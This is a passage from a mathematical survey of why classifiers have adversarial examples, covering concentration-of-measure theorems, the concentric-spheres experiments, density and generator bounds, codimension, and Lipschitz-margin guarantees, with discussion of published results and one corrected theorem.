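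Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the argument to training. A set of m training examples is a point in a space with m independent coordinates, so an attacker who knows the whole set can bring about almost any unwanted outcome by replacing about √m examples with other, correctly labelled ones. By their formula, if training on 50,000 random examples has a 1 per cent chance of producing a classifier that mislabels a chosen input, replacing 679 of them can raise that chance to 99 per cent.

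### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues built a task from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions to test whether trained networks behave as the geometry predicts when the data distribution is known exactly. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer sphere 1.3, and a random input is equally likely to come from either. A simple rule can classify every input correctly by comparing its distance from the centre with any fixed number between 1 and 1.3.

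The network had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million random points. It made no mistakes on 20 million others, 10 million from each sphere. Some researchers had proposed that adversarial examples arise because an attack pushes an input off the surface where real data lie, into regions where the network was not trained. To rule out this explanation, Gilmer and colleagues searched for the network's errors only on the sphere where the search began.

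The search starts at a random point and computes the direction in which a small step most increases the network's loss, a measure of how badly its output fits the true label. It takes a step of 0.01 in that direction, rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, and repeats this until the network makes a mistake or the search reaches 1,000 steps. Rescaling keeps every point on the same sphere, so each has the same true label as the starting point and is equally likely to occur in the data.

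Even under this restriction, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Leaving the data surface therefore cannot explain these nearby errors, at least for this task.

Two-dimensional slices through the centre help explain how such a network passed the test. Each slice cuts the two spheres in concentric circles. In a random slice, the network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the circles, but the network misclassified the entire outer circle in a slice through two directions that the search found. A circle has measure zero on a sphere in 500 dimensions, so randomly drawn test points would never land on it.

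The effect depended on the dimension. In two dimensions, training on 100 points removed all errors on the circles. Between 10 and 90 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors after enough training, though some may have remained. In 100 dimensions it kept finding them at an average distance of about 0.7, and in 500 dimensions the distance settled near 0.18.

### The greatest possible distance

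For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. Among all error regions of measure δ, a cap has the greatest average distance. In high dimensions, the height of a random point approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of measure δ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n. Since typical points lie near the equator, the average distance to an error is at most about

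Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n.

In 500 dimensions, if a classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most 0.10. To double that limit, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs: the network with two hidden layers, a much larger one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and a simple one whose hidden units square their inputs. They trained each design on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 or unlimited points, with four runs per amount of data, each from different random starting weights. At several moments during training, they used a million random points to estimate the error rate and 100 searches to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

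The measured distances were close to the limit for all three designs. A few were slightly above it, which is possible because the estimates are noisy and a search may miss the nearest error. The result suggests that these networks' errors form compact, cap-like regions, since scattered errors of the same total measure could be much closer to typical points. It fits poorly with Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, although a search that follows the loss could miss tiny pockets.

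The comparison covers only networks with error rates high enough to measure on a million points. The network that passed the test of 20 million had errors somewhat closer than the geometry requires. It made no mistakes on 10 million inner points, so its error rate there was very probably below 3 in 10 million. The limit on distance for that rate is 0.22, and higher if the errors were rarer, but the search found errors at 0.18.

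### A network that is wrong along most axes

The network with squaring units is simple enough to analyse exactly. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed by different amounts along 500 perpendicular axes. If z₁ to z₅₀₀ are a point's coordinates along these axes, the network assigns the point to the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

The network makes no mistakes on either sphere if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If α₁ is 1.2, for example, the network computes a sum of 1.2 for the point at distance 1 along the first axis and assigns it to the outer sphere, although the point belongs to the inner one.

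After training on a million points, this network also made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper's text gives 325 of 500 coefficients outside that range and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while the caption to a histogram gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

The network can be this accurate because its mistakes along different axes cancel. Each squared coordinate of a random inner point averages 1/500, so the weighted sum of the squared coordinates is close to the average coefficient. The network is almost always right if the average coefficient is near 0.8.

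In an extreme case, 250 coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, so all 500 are wrong. A random inner point has about half of its squared length along the first 250 axes. The network misclassifies the point only if that share exceeds three quarters, which happens with probability about 10⁻¹⁷. But rotating the point by 15 degrees can raise the share from one half to three quarters, so a typical point is about 0.26 from an error. A spherical cap with the same measure as the error set would be about 0.37 away.

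Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only 38 per cent of the input coordinates can tell the spheres apart with an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

### Classifiers that make no errors

The theorem does not apply to a classifier whose error region is empty, and such classifiers exist for the two spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the squaring network on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients fell within the permitted range, so that network has no adversarial examples on the spheres.

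Ordinary training does not reliably find weights that make no errors, or keep them once it has them. In another experiment, the squaring network started with weights that made no errors and was trained further. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst loss that a search could find rose sharply, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall while the decision boundary moves past a few points that almost never occur.

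Even a nearly perfect classifier can have errors close to most inputs. On the sphere in 150,528 dimensions, typical inputs can be 30 degrees away from every error only if the error rate is below about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁰, which is too low for any random test to confirm. Classifiers of real images usually have error rates that a test of ordinary size can measure, so for them the premise that errors are not too rare is the easiest of the three to grant. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not require this premise, but it does require each class to be spread out.

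### Whether an attacker can find the error

The theorem guarantees that an error exists nearby but doesn't show how to find it, and random trials are very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a classifier of 1,023-bit strings errs on those with at most 462 ones. A string with 512 ones is 50 flips from the nearest error, but 50 randomly chosen flips reach an error only if every flip turns a 1 into a 0. The probability of this is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

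An attacker who learns from each trial can do much better. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gave the first efficient attack for inputs with independent coordinates under the Hamming distance, but only for fairly high error rates. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) removed this restriction in *Computational Concentration of Measure*. Their algorithm finds an error within the distance that the geometry guarantees, up to a constant factor, and runs in time polynomial in n when the error rate is 1/poly(n).

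The algorithm goes through the coordinates one at a time. For each, it estimates the probability that the input would end up in the error region if all later coordinates were redrawn at random, and it changes the current coordinate if that multiplies the probability by enough. It only needs to draw random inputs and check whether a given input is an error, so it can run without knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Etesami and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm of this kind must check inputs far from the original, even though the error it finds is close.

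Independent coordinates are essential here. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task in which nearby errors exist but efficient attackers cannot find them, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They started with a task that has a vulnerable classifier and attached a digital signature to each input, a short string that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match.

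An attacker who alters the input therefore needs a new signature for it. Because signatures are short, the altered input with its correct signature is still close to the original, so a nearby error exists, but finding it requires forging a signature. Each input also carries its own public key, encoded so that replacing the key would take too many changes. In a second construction, the classifier must label every input and cannot reject any. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time.

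The construction does not contradict the algorithm of Etesami and colleagues, because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates are not independent. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can be protected in a similar way.

Neural networks trained in the usual way have no such protection, and on the two spheres a simple search found errors close to the theoretical limit. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that small changes to the input can alter the output of convolutional networks, a standard design for images, when their weights are random, but it gave no way to find these changes. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single step along the gradient, the direction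 in which the output changes fastest, is enough to alter the output with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For typical inputs x with n coordinates, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

Their proof shows that the network's output, whose sign gives the label, is moderate in size, and that the gradient is not too small and barely changes over the step. The output therefore moves toward zero at a steady rate along the step and soon crosses it. The proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth units, and a change of label in an untrained network is not necessarily an error. The proof does not assume that the data are concentrated, so its agreement with the 1/√n of the error-region theorem is no evidence that the two results have the same cause.

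### Errors closer than the geometry requires

The theorem sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but no lower limit. For networks trained on the two spheres, the nearest errors were almost as far away as the theorem allows, but on images they are much closer.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for an error region that would contain few MNIST digits but lie far from most of them. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and made a flat cut across it, with 1 per cent of the training images on the far side. The region beyond the cut also contained 1 per cent of the test images, and its average ℓ2 distance from the test images was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. A network trained to resist attacks had twice that error rate, 1.4 per cent, but its errors were almost four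 times as far away, at an estimated distance of 5.0, which Gilmer and colleagues expect to be somewhat too high.

Robustness on MNIST can therefore improve without the error rate falling, which is impossible on the spheres for a classifier already at the limit. For photographs, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) likewise found a hypothetical error region whose robust risk is about a third of that of a leading robust network. The geometry of the data does not explain why trained networks are so much less robust than classifiers with these error regions would be.

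The MNIST result also shows why the premise of a concentrated space is the hardest to defend. A sphere extends equally in all directions, but most of the variation among MNIST digits lies in about 100 of the 784 perpendicular directions. Suppose data follow a normal distribution in which one direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance. If the errors are the 1 per cent of points furthest along that direction, the error region begins at about 0.74 of a typical point's distance from the centre. Adding thousands of dimensions does not bring the region any closer if that direction keeps its share of the variance.

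How close an error region lies to most images depends on its direction as well as its rarity. When Gilmer and colleagues made the cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, the region beyond it had a measure of only 1 in 10,000, but its average distance was 0.084. A network's errors can thus be very rare and still very close to most images, even when the data would allow rare errors to be far away.

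Gilmer and colleagues think that a similar theorem may hold for stretched distributions if enough directions have large variance. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that it could also hold for images if a smooth function generates them from a concentrated space. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class instead occupies a tiny region far from the others.

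## Smooth data distributions, and data confined to a tiny volume

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so any theorem about image classifiers has to assume something about it. Shafahi and colleagues assume that no class is too densely concentrated in any part of the cube of possible images. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a smooth function of random noise. Under either assumption, most images can lie close to one with a different label even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Neither theorem applies to data whose classes are densely concentrated and far enough apart.

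### Classes with a limited density

A class's density at a point of the cube measures how common its images are there, compared with a uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, while one spread evenly over a hundredth of the cube has density 100 there and 0 elsewhere. The density ceiling U is the highest value the density reaches, so the class occupies at least 1/U of the cube's volume.

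Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier that labels every point of the cube, and a class whose label covers at most half of the volume. (Only one label can cover more than half.) Take a random image from this class. With probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

either the classifier mislabels the image, or a change of ℓ2 length at most ε gives it a different label.

The proof uses the cube inequality from earlier. Let R be the region that carries the class's label. Everything outside R has at least half of the volume, so expanding it by ε covers at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube. An image of the class is safe only if it escapes this expansion, which means that it lies in R and more than ε from every other label. The safe region therefore has a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). For any positive z, the normal distribution satisfies

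1 − Φ(z) < exp(−z²/2)/(z·√(2π)),

and setting z = √(2π)·ε turns the right-hand side into exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The density never exceeds U, so the class has at most U times this much probability in the safe region.

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent where the proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out. The error comes from the appendix, where a formula for the normal distribution is missing the ½ in its exponent, and it makes the printed bound false in high dimensions. Suppose a class fills the 3,072-dimensional cube evenly and the classifier assigns it the half where the coordinates average more than ½. At ε = 2, about 2 images in a trillion are safe, but the printed bound allows at most 1.

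In the corrected version, U has little effect on the distance until U is astronomically large. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 99 per cent of a class's images either already have another label or are within 1.05 of an image that does. The distance rises to 2.25 for a class that fills a millionth of the cube, and to 8.6 for one that fills 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it. By comparison, two random 32×32-pixel thumbnails are about 23 apart.

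Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for attacks that change only a few coordinates. The bound is 1 − 2U·exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of coordinates changed. With U = 2, changing 136 of a thumbnail's 3,072 colour values is enough to cause misclassification for 99 per cent of images.

### Why perfect classifiers are included

The density theorem, unlike the error-region theorem, covers classifiers that make no errors. The expanding set is everything outside R, and that set has at least half of the volume however good the classifier is.

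Suppose the images are random static, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an image is labelled "bright" if its values average more than ½ and "dark" otherwise. A classifier that computes the average never makes a mistake. Yet 99 per cent of thumbnails lie within a distance of 0.75 of an image with the opposite label, because shifting every value by less than four brightness steps is enough to move the average across ½.

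The true label changes along with the output here, so the classifier is still right. The low upper bounds on the density only force the classes to lie close together.

### Why the bound is weak for small changes to every pixel

The theorem also holds for the ℓ∞ distance, because the largest change to a single value never exceeds the ℓ2 length of the whole change. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is short in a cube of thousands of dimensions, but an ℓ∞ distance of 1 lets an attacker replace the image with any other.

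At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, the formula guarantees nothing. With the exact value of Φ, it guarantees that 6 per cent of images are vulnerable if two classes are each spread evenly over half of the cube. A better proof would not raise this figure, because cutting the cube in half across one axis produces a set whose neighbourhood grows slowly and gives the same 6 per cent.

Shafahi and colleagues note that the guarantee gets stronger when there are many labels. With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, at least one covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class fills such a region evenly, at least 22 per cent of its images are within 0.03 of another label.

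### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues start from generative models, which turn random noise into realistic images. The noise is a latent vector z, made up of d independent standard normal numbers, and a function g, the generator, turns it into an image g(z). In a good generator, a small step in the latent space changes the image gradually. Fawzi and colleagues express this with a modulus of continuity, an increasing function ω such that, for any two latent vectors,

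‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖).

If the image changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, ω(t) is simply L·t, and L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

Let a classifier divide the generated images among K labels, and let pᵢ be the probability that a random image gets label i. The probability that some change of size at most ε alters a random image's label is at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(ε)) − Φ(aᵢ)], where aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

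If no label has a probability above one half, the sum is at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(ε)²/2).

The proof gives each latent vector the label of its image. For label i, the set of vectors with any other label has measure 1 − pᵢ. By the Gaussian inequality, expanding this set by a distance t covers at least Φ(aᵢ + t) of the latent space. The newly covered vectors all have label i, and each lies within t of a vector with a different label. With t = ω⁻¹(ε), the images of the two vectors are at most ε apart. Each vector has only one label, so the measures of the newly covered sets add up to at least the sum above.

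The number of pixels does not appear in the generator theorem. The images produced by a generator with 100 latent dimensions have zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional cube, so U is infinite and the density theorem guarantees nothing. The generator theorem still applies, so confining data to a tiny volume is not enough to make robustness possible. The altered image also comes from the generator, so it lies on the same surface as the original data.

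The size of the guaranteed change depends on L. A typical latent vector has a length of about √d, and Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to the same typical length. A change of 2L is enough to alter the label of at least 83 per cent of images, so vulnerability is severe when L is far below √d. For d = 100 and L = 1, a typical image has a length of 10, and half of all images are within 0.67 of another label if there are two equally likely labels, 0.36 if there are ten, and 0.20 if there are 1,000.

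Flat boundaries in the latent space are the most robust, and scattered regions are much less robust. If two labels alternate between adjacent unit cubes of a 100-dimensional latent space, like the colours of a checkerboard, at least 63 per cent of latent vectors lie within 0.01 of the other label. With a flat boundary through the centre, 0.8 per cent do.

Fawzi and colleagues also extend the theorem to attacks that work on two classifiers at once. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no label is too common, the guaranteed probability that a single change alters both labels falls by only 2δ. This may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

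They calculated the bound for two image collections, using generators with 100 latent dimensions. For a quarter of the images, the theorem guaranteed a change of label within 36 per cent of the image's length as a vector on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and within 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. The tested networks' labels changed at less than a tenth of those distances, even when the altered image had to come from the generator. This kind of smoothness therefore accounts for only a small part of the networks' weakness.

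The theorem also applies to human vision, since a person who names images is a classifier. If small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with very many latent dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues find no contradiction at 100 dimensions, where the bounds are large, but think one could arise for more complex images.

A gap between the classes can weaken the theorem's guarantee, because ω(t) need not approach zero as t does. If the generator jumps across a gap between two classes, ω(t) is at least as large as the gap for every positive t, so the theorem guarantees nothing about changes shorter than the gap. A model with a separate generator for each class can have such gaps.

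### How crowding empties the density bound

A small change to the example of random static removes the vulnerability. Colour values are still drawn uniformly, but from 0 to ½ for dark images and from ½ to 1 for bright ones. Each class now fills 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, so U is 2ⁿ, about 10⁹²⁵ for a thumbnail. The density theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random thumbnails.

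The classifier that compares the average with ½ still makes no mistakes, but a typical image is now 13.9 from the opposite label. An attacker has to shift the values by an average of a quarter of the full brightness range. The distance is √n/4, which grows at the same rate as the other distances in the cube, so a higher resolution does not help the attacker.

Each colour value still varies over half of its range, which hardly sounds like confinement, but a factor of one half in each of 3,072 dimensions makes the volume vanishingly small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put this in general form. If a class fits in a box of volume exp(−λn), and γ = ε²/n is the mean squared error of the change, the bound becomes

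1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π·√(nγ)).

When πγ is greater than λ, the bound gets stronger as n grows. When πγ is less than λ, the subtracted term grows exponentially and the bound is vacuous in high dimensions. Their estimates of λ for real image classes are far above πγ.

### Robustness requires a small volume

An empty bound does not prove that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues prove two theorems on that question, one giving a necessary condition for robustness and the other a sufficient condition. They use the corrupted-instance definition and assume the data lie in a ball of radius 1, with none within ε of its surface.

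Suppose a classifier has a robust risk of at most δ against perturbations of ℓ2 length ε. Then for at least one class, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images lies in a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region with that class's label.

The overall risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a risk of δ or less. Let A be the region the classifier assigns to that class, and let the core of A be the set of points whose ε-neighbourhood lies inside A. Any image of the class outside the core is either mislabelled or within ε of a point with a different label, so at least a fraction 1 − δ of the class lies in the core.

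It remains to show that the core is small. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which appeared earlier in a form about midpoints, also covers sums. If one adds every point of a set E to every point of a set F, the result has a volume of at least

vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ vol(E)^(1/n) + vol(F)^(1/n).

Let E be the core and F a ball of radius ε around the origin. Their sum fits inside A, by the definition of the core. The ball of radius ε has ε times the radius of the unit ball, and the unit ball contains A, so vol(F)^(1/n) is at least ε·vol(A)^(1/n). Substituting this gives

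vol(core)^(1/n) ≤ (1 − ε)·vol(A)^(1/n),

and raising both sides to the n-th power gives vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·vol(A).

For ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the core has less than 10⁻¹³³ of the volume of A. The requirement is milder than it sounds, because a class that evenly fills a ball of radius 0.9 would meet it. Almost all of the unit ball's volume lies outside that smaller ball.

Pal and colleagues also discuss a trivial case in which 95 per cent of images show dogs, 5 per cent show cats, and the classifier always outputs "dog". Its robust risk is 5 per cent at any ε. It labels the whole ball "dog", so the theorem implies only a weak form of localisation. When the classes are equally common, the theorem applies to all K of them, with Kδ in place of δ.

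### Localisation with separation is enough

Localisation alone cannot guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes might be concentrated in the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least a share 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of class k's images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ + γ against perturbations of size up to ε.

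The classifier gives label k to every point that is within ε of Sₖ but not within ε of any other class's set. If an image in Sₖ is more than 2ε from all the other sets, moving it by up to ε leaves it within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so it keeps its label. Only images outside Sₖ or within 2ε of another set can be misclassified after such a move, and they make up at most δ + γ of the class.

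This proof never uses the volume of the sets. The separation between the classes protects them from adversarial perturbations, and small volume is a consequence of that separation, because in a concentrated high-dimensional space two sets that are far apart cannot both be large.

The theorem does not give a practical way to find the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from averages over the data, not directly from individual examples.

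### A robust flat cut on the sphere

Pal and colleagues illustrate localisation with two equally common classes on the unit sphere. Class 1 surrounds a fixed point P, and the angle between P and a random member of the class is uniform between 0 and 0.1 radians. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere.

Nearly all of the area within 0.1 of P lies close to the outer edge, so a uniform angle requires an enormous density near the centre. At angle θ from P, the density is proportional to 1/(sin θ)ⁿ⁻², which is infinite at P itself. The density theorem for the sphere, which has the form

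1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

with the density ceiling V in the place of U, therefore guarantees nothing for class 1.

A flat cut that slices off the cap around P classifies every point correctly. An attacker who can move points by ε, for ε up to 0.1, succeeds against the members of class 1 within ε of the cap's edge, which are a fraction ε/0.1 of that class. Hardly any of class 2 is close to the cap, because a cap this small covers almost none of the sphere's area. The total risk is therefore about 5ε, or 5 per cent at ε = 0.01.

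The cut is robust only for ε well below 0.1, since at 0.1 every member of class 1 is vulnerable. But the average distance from class 1 to the cut is 0.05 whatever the dimension n, whereas for a class spread evenly over half of the sphere it shrinks like 1/√n. If class 2 is instead confined to the opposite hemisphere, a cut midway across the gap protects every point against moves of up to 0.73.

Their other example shows that a fixed distance can still be small relative to the distance between points. In a cube with sides of length 2, class 1 has a first coordinate very close to zero, class 2 has a second coordinate very close to zero, and all other coordinates are uniform. The two slabs cross, but a classifier exists with a robust risk of about 2ε, or 2 per cent at ε = 0.01. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points of this cube are about 45 apart. An attacker can change the label of a typical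 point by altering two coordinates, which moves the point by less than 1, a tiny change by the standards used for images.

### Enlarging images without adding detail

If high dimension alone caused vulnerability, enlarging an image would make it easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a theorem about enlarged MNIST digits, in which each pixel becomes a b×b block of identical pixels. With b = 4, a 28×28 digit becomes a 112×112 image, and the dimension rises from 784 to 12,544.

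The theorem is that the ℓ2 distance at which adversarial examples become unavoidable grows by a factor of exactly b. Every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of a class if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share.

Both directions of the proof build one classifier from another:

- Given any classifier for enlarged digits, one can classify a small digit by enlarging it first. By assumption, a change of length ε fools this combination for a share p of the class. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, which multiplies its length by b, so a change of length bε fools the classifier for enlarged digits.
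- Given any classifier for small digits, one can classify an enlarged digit by averaging each block. Averaging reduces a change of length bε to a length of at most ε, so whatever fools the combination also gives a successful attack of length at most ε on the small digit.

The typical distance between images also grows by a factor of b, so the unavoidable limit stays the same as a share of that distance and as a typical change per pixel. Higher dimension by itself therefore does not cause adversarial examples. The density theorem does not contradict this, because neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are copies of one another, and the class becomes more concentrated as fast as the cube gains dimensions.

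Shafahi and colleagues found that networks trained in the usual way were far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals, although the theorem rules out any such difference in the best achievable robustness. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the distance needed to fool it roughly doubled each time the width of the images doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. The extra weakness therefore came from ordinary training. Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, however, so the theorem does not determine how the limit on robustness changes for them.

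### Blurring a thin surface

Enlarged digits fill no volume, because all the pixels in a block are equal. The same is true of any data on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, and U is then infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel blurs the surface. The blurred data have positive volume and a finite U, so the density theorem applies to them.

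The reply is correct, but the resulting bound is too weak to matter if the surface has far fewer dimensions than the cube. Suppose the noise shifts each colour value by up to 0.1 in either direction. The blurred surface is then only about 0.2 thick in almost every direction, so U is roughly 5ⁿ. The theorem, using the formula of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, then guarantees nothing until the typical change per value reaches about 0.72 of the full brightness range. Even noise of up to 0.25, which would ruin most pictures, lowers this figure only to 0.47.

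### Directions that leave the data

Thin data surfaces allow robust classifiers but may make them harder to find through training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute this difficulty to codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the surface. A curve in three-dimensional space has codimension 2, and a 20-dimensional surface in the space of thumbnails would have codimension 3,052.

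A robust classifier has to correctly classify every point within ε of the surface. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the whole space, but ordinary training data lie only on the surface. A network can therefore classify the surface perfectly and still be wrong at points near it. A higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to leave the surface.

To isolate the effect, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each, and added extra dimensions in which all the data were zero. The networks' robustness fell steadily as dimensions were added, even though the circles stayed the same. Nearly all of the attacks they computed were within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the circles. With 500 extra dimensions, 93 per cent were within 10 degrees.

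A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labelled these attacked points almost perfectly in every dimension. If an attack moves a point straight out of the plane by a distance v, then by Pythagoras' theorem its squared distance to every training point grows by v², so the closest training point stays the closest. High codimension is therefore harmless to some classifiers, whereas the spreading of data in the density and generator theorems affects all of them.

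Training on the neighbourhoods of the data points does not easily solve the problem. In another experiment, the data lay on two parallel squares, 2 apart, with sides of length 20, and balls of radius 1 around 450 training points covered both squares. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a bound that implies these balls fill less than 1 per cent of the tube of radius 1 around the squares in 500 dimensions. Adversarial training on this data still left errors within the tube, and they were easier to find at higher codimension.

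*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) later proved a version of the claim for networks with two layers of a standard type. A larger gap between the dimensions of the data and the space does not affect how well such a network classifies new data, but it makes the network more vulnerable to changes that move a point off the surface.

The codimension argument cannot explain every adversarial example. The two spheres in 500 dimensions have a codimension of only 1, and Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the training points covered those spheres too sparsely, but no feasible number of points could cover a 499-dimensional sphere densely. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* rejects the argument as a full explanation because Stutz and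 colleagues (2019) also found adversarial examples on the data surface. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), that same study placed ordinary adversarial examples off the surface and treated those on it as plain generalisation errors. The same network can have adversarial examples both on and off the surface.

In principle, a classifier can remove most of its weakness to perturbations that leave the surface. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that it first replaces any input with the closest image the generator can produce. Suppose an attack moves a generated image x to x′, and the closest generated image to x′ is x″. Then x″ is at least as close to x′ as x is, so the distance from x to x″ is at most twice the distance from x to x′. If changing the label along the surface takes a distance r, changing it in any direction now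 takes at least r/2.

The networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 were far from this ratio. For a quarter of the images, an ordinary network's label could be changed by moving the image 0.02 per cent of its length if any direction was allowed, but it took 0.59 per cent along the generator's surface. Adversarial training raised the first distance tenfold, to 0.2 per cent, but the second only to 0.83 per cent. Both are still far below the 10 per cent at which the generator theorem guarantees that the label can be changed for that many images.

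## Smooth classifiers: what a limit on slope can and cannot prevent

An obvious remedy for adversarial examples is a classifier whose output can only change gradually. Labels have to jump somewhere, but most classifiers derive the label from a numerical score, and designers can limit how steeply that score changes.

### Margin and slope

Take a classifier that outputs one label when its score is positive and another when it is negative. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L·r. An input whose score is m away from zero therefore keeps its label within a distance of

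m/L.

The number m is the input's margin. With more than two labels, the classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. The margin is then the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, and the guaranteed distance is m/(L√2), according to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls while the second-highest rises.

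The robustness guarantee depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, the limit on slope. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the margins and the slope by 1,000 too, but changes no labels. Neither a large margin nor a small L is therefore evidence of robustness on its own. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that a network with L = 1 trained without regard to its margins may have guarantees that are correct but close to zero.

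Computing L exactly for a trained network is NP-hard, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness*. Upper bounds on L are often much too loose, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. Some designers therefore build networks entirely from parts that cannot increase distances, so that L is at most 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. They increased the share of images with a correct label guaranteed against changes of ℓ2 length 1 by up to 8 per cent over earlier networks of this kind.

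Requiring a smooth score does not by itself rule out any classifier, however fragile. von Berg and colleagues use the signed distance as a score, which is an input's distance to the nearest point with the other label, positive for one label and negative for the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 however the labels are arranged. Even a classifier whose labels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard has such a score, but its margins are tiny. The question is therefore how large the margins of a smooth score can be.

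### A smooth score on a concentrated space

On a high-dimensional sphere, they can only be small. Let f be any function on the unit sphere with Lipschitz constant L, and let M be its median. The set A where f is at most M covers at least half of the sphere. Within a distance ε of A, the function cannot exceed M + Lε, so larger values can occur only outside the expansion A(ε), on a share of the sphere no greater than α(ε). The same argument applied to the set where f is at least M limits the values below M − Lε. With the bound of Aubrun and colleagues for α, the share of the sphere on which f differs from M by more than t is at most

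exp(−nt²/(2L²)).

This result is known as Lévy's lemma. In 3,072 dimensions, a function with L = 1 is within 0.05 of its median on at least 97.8 per cent of the sphere, even though its values at opposite poles can differ by as much as 2. On an ordinary globe, height also has L = 1, but it is within 0.05 of its median on only 5 per cent of the surface.

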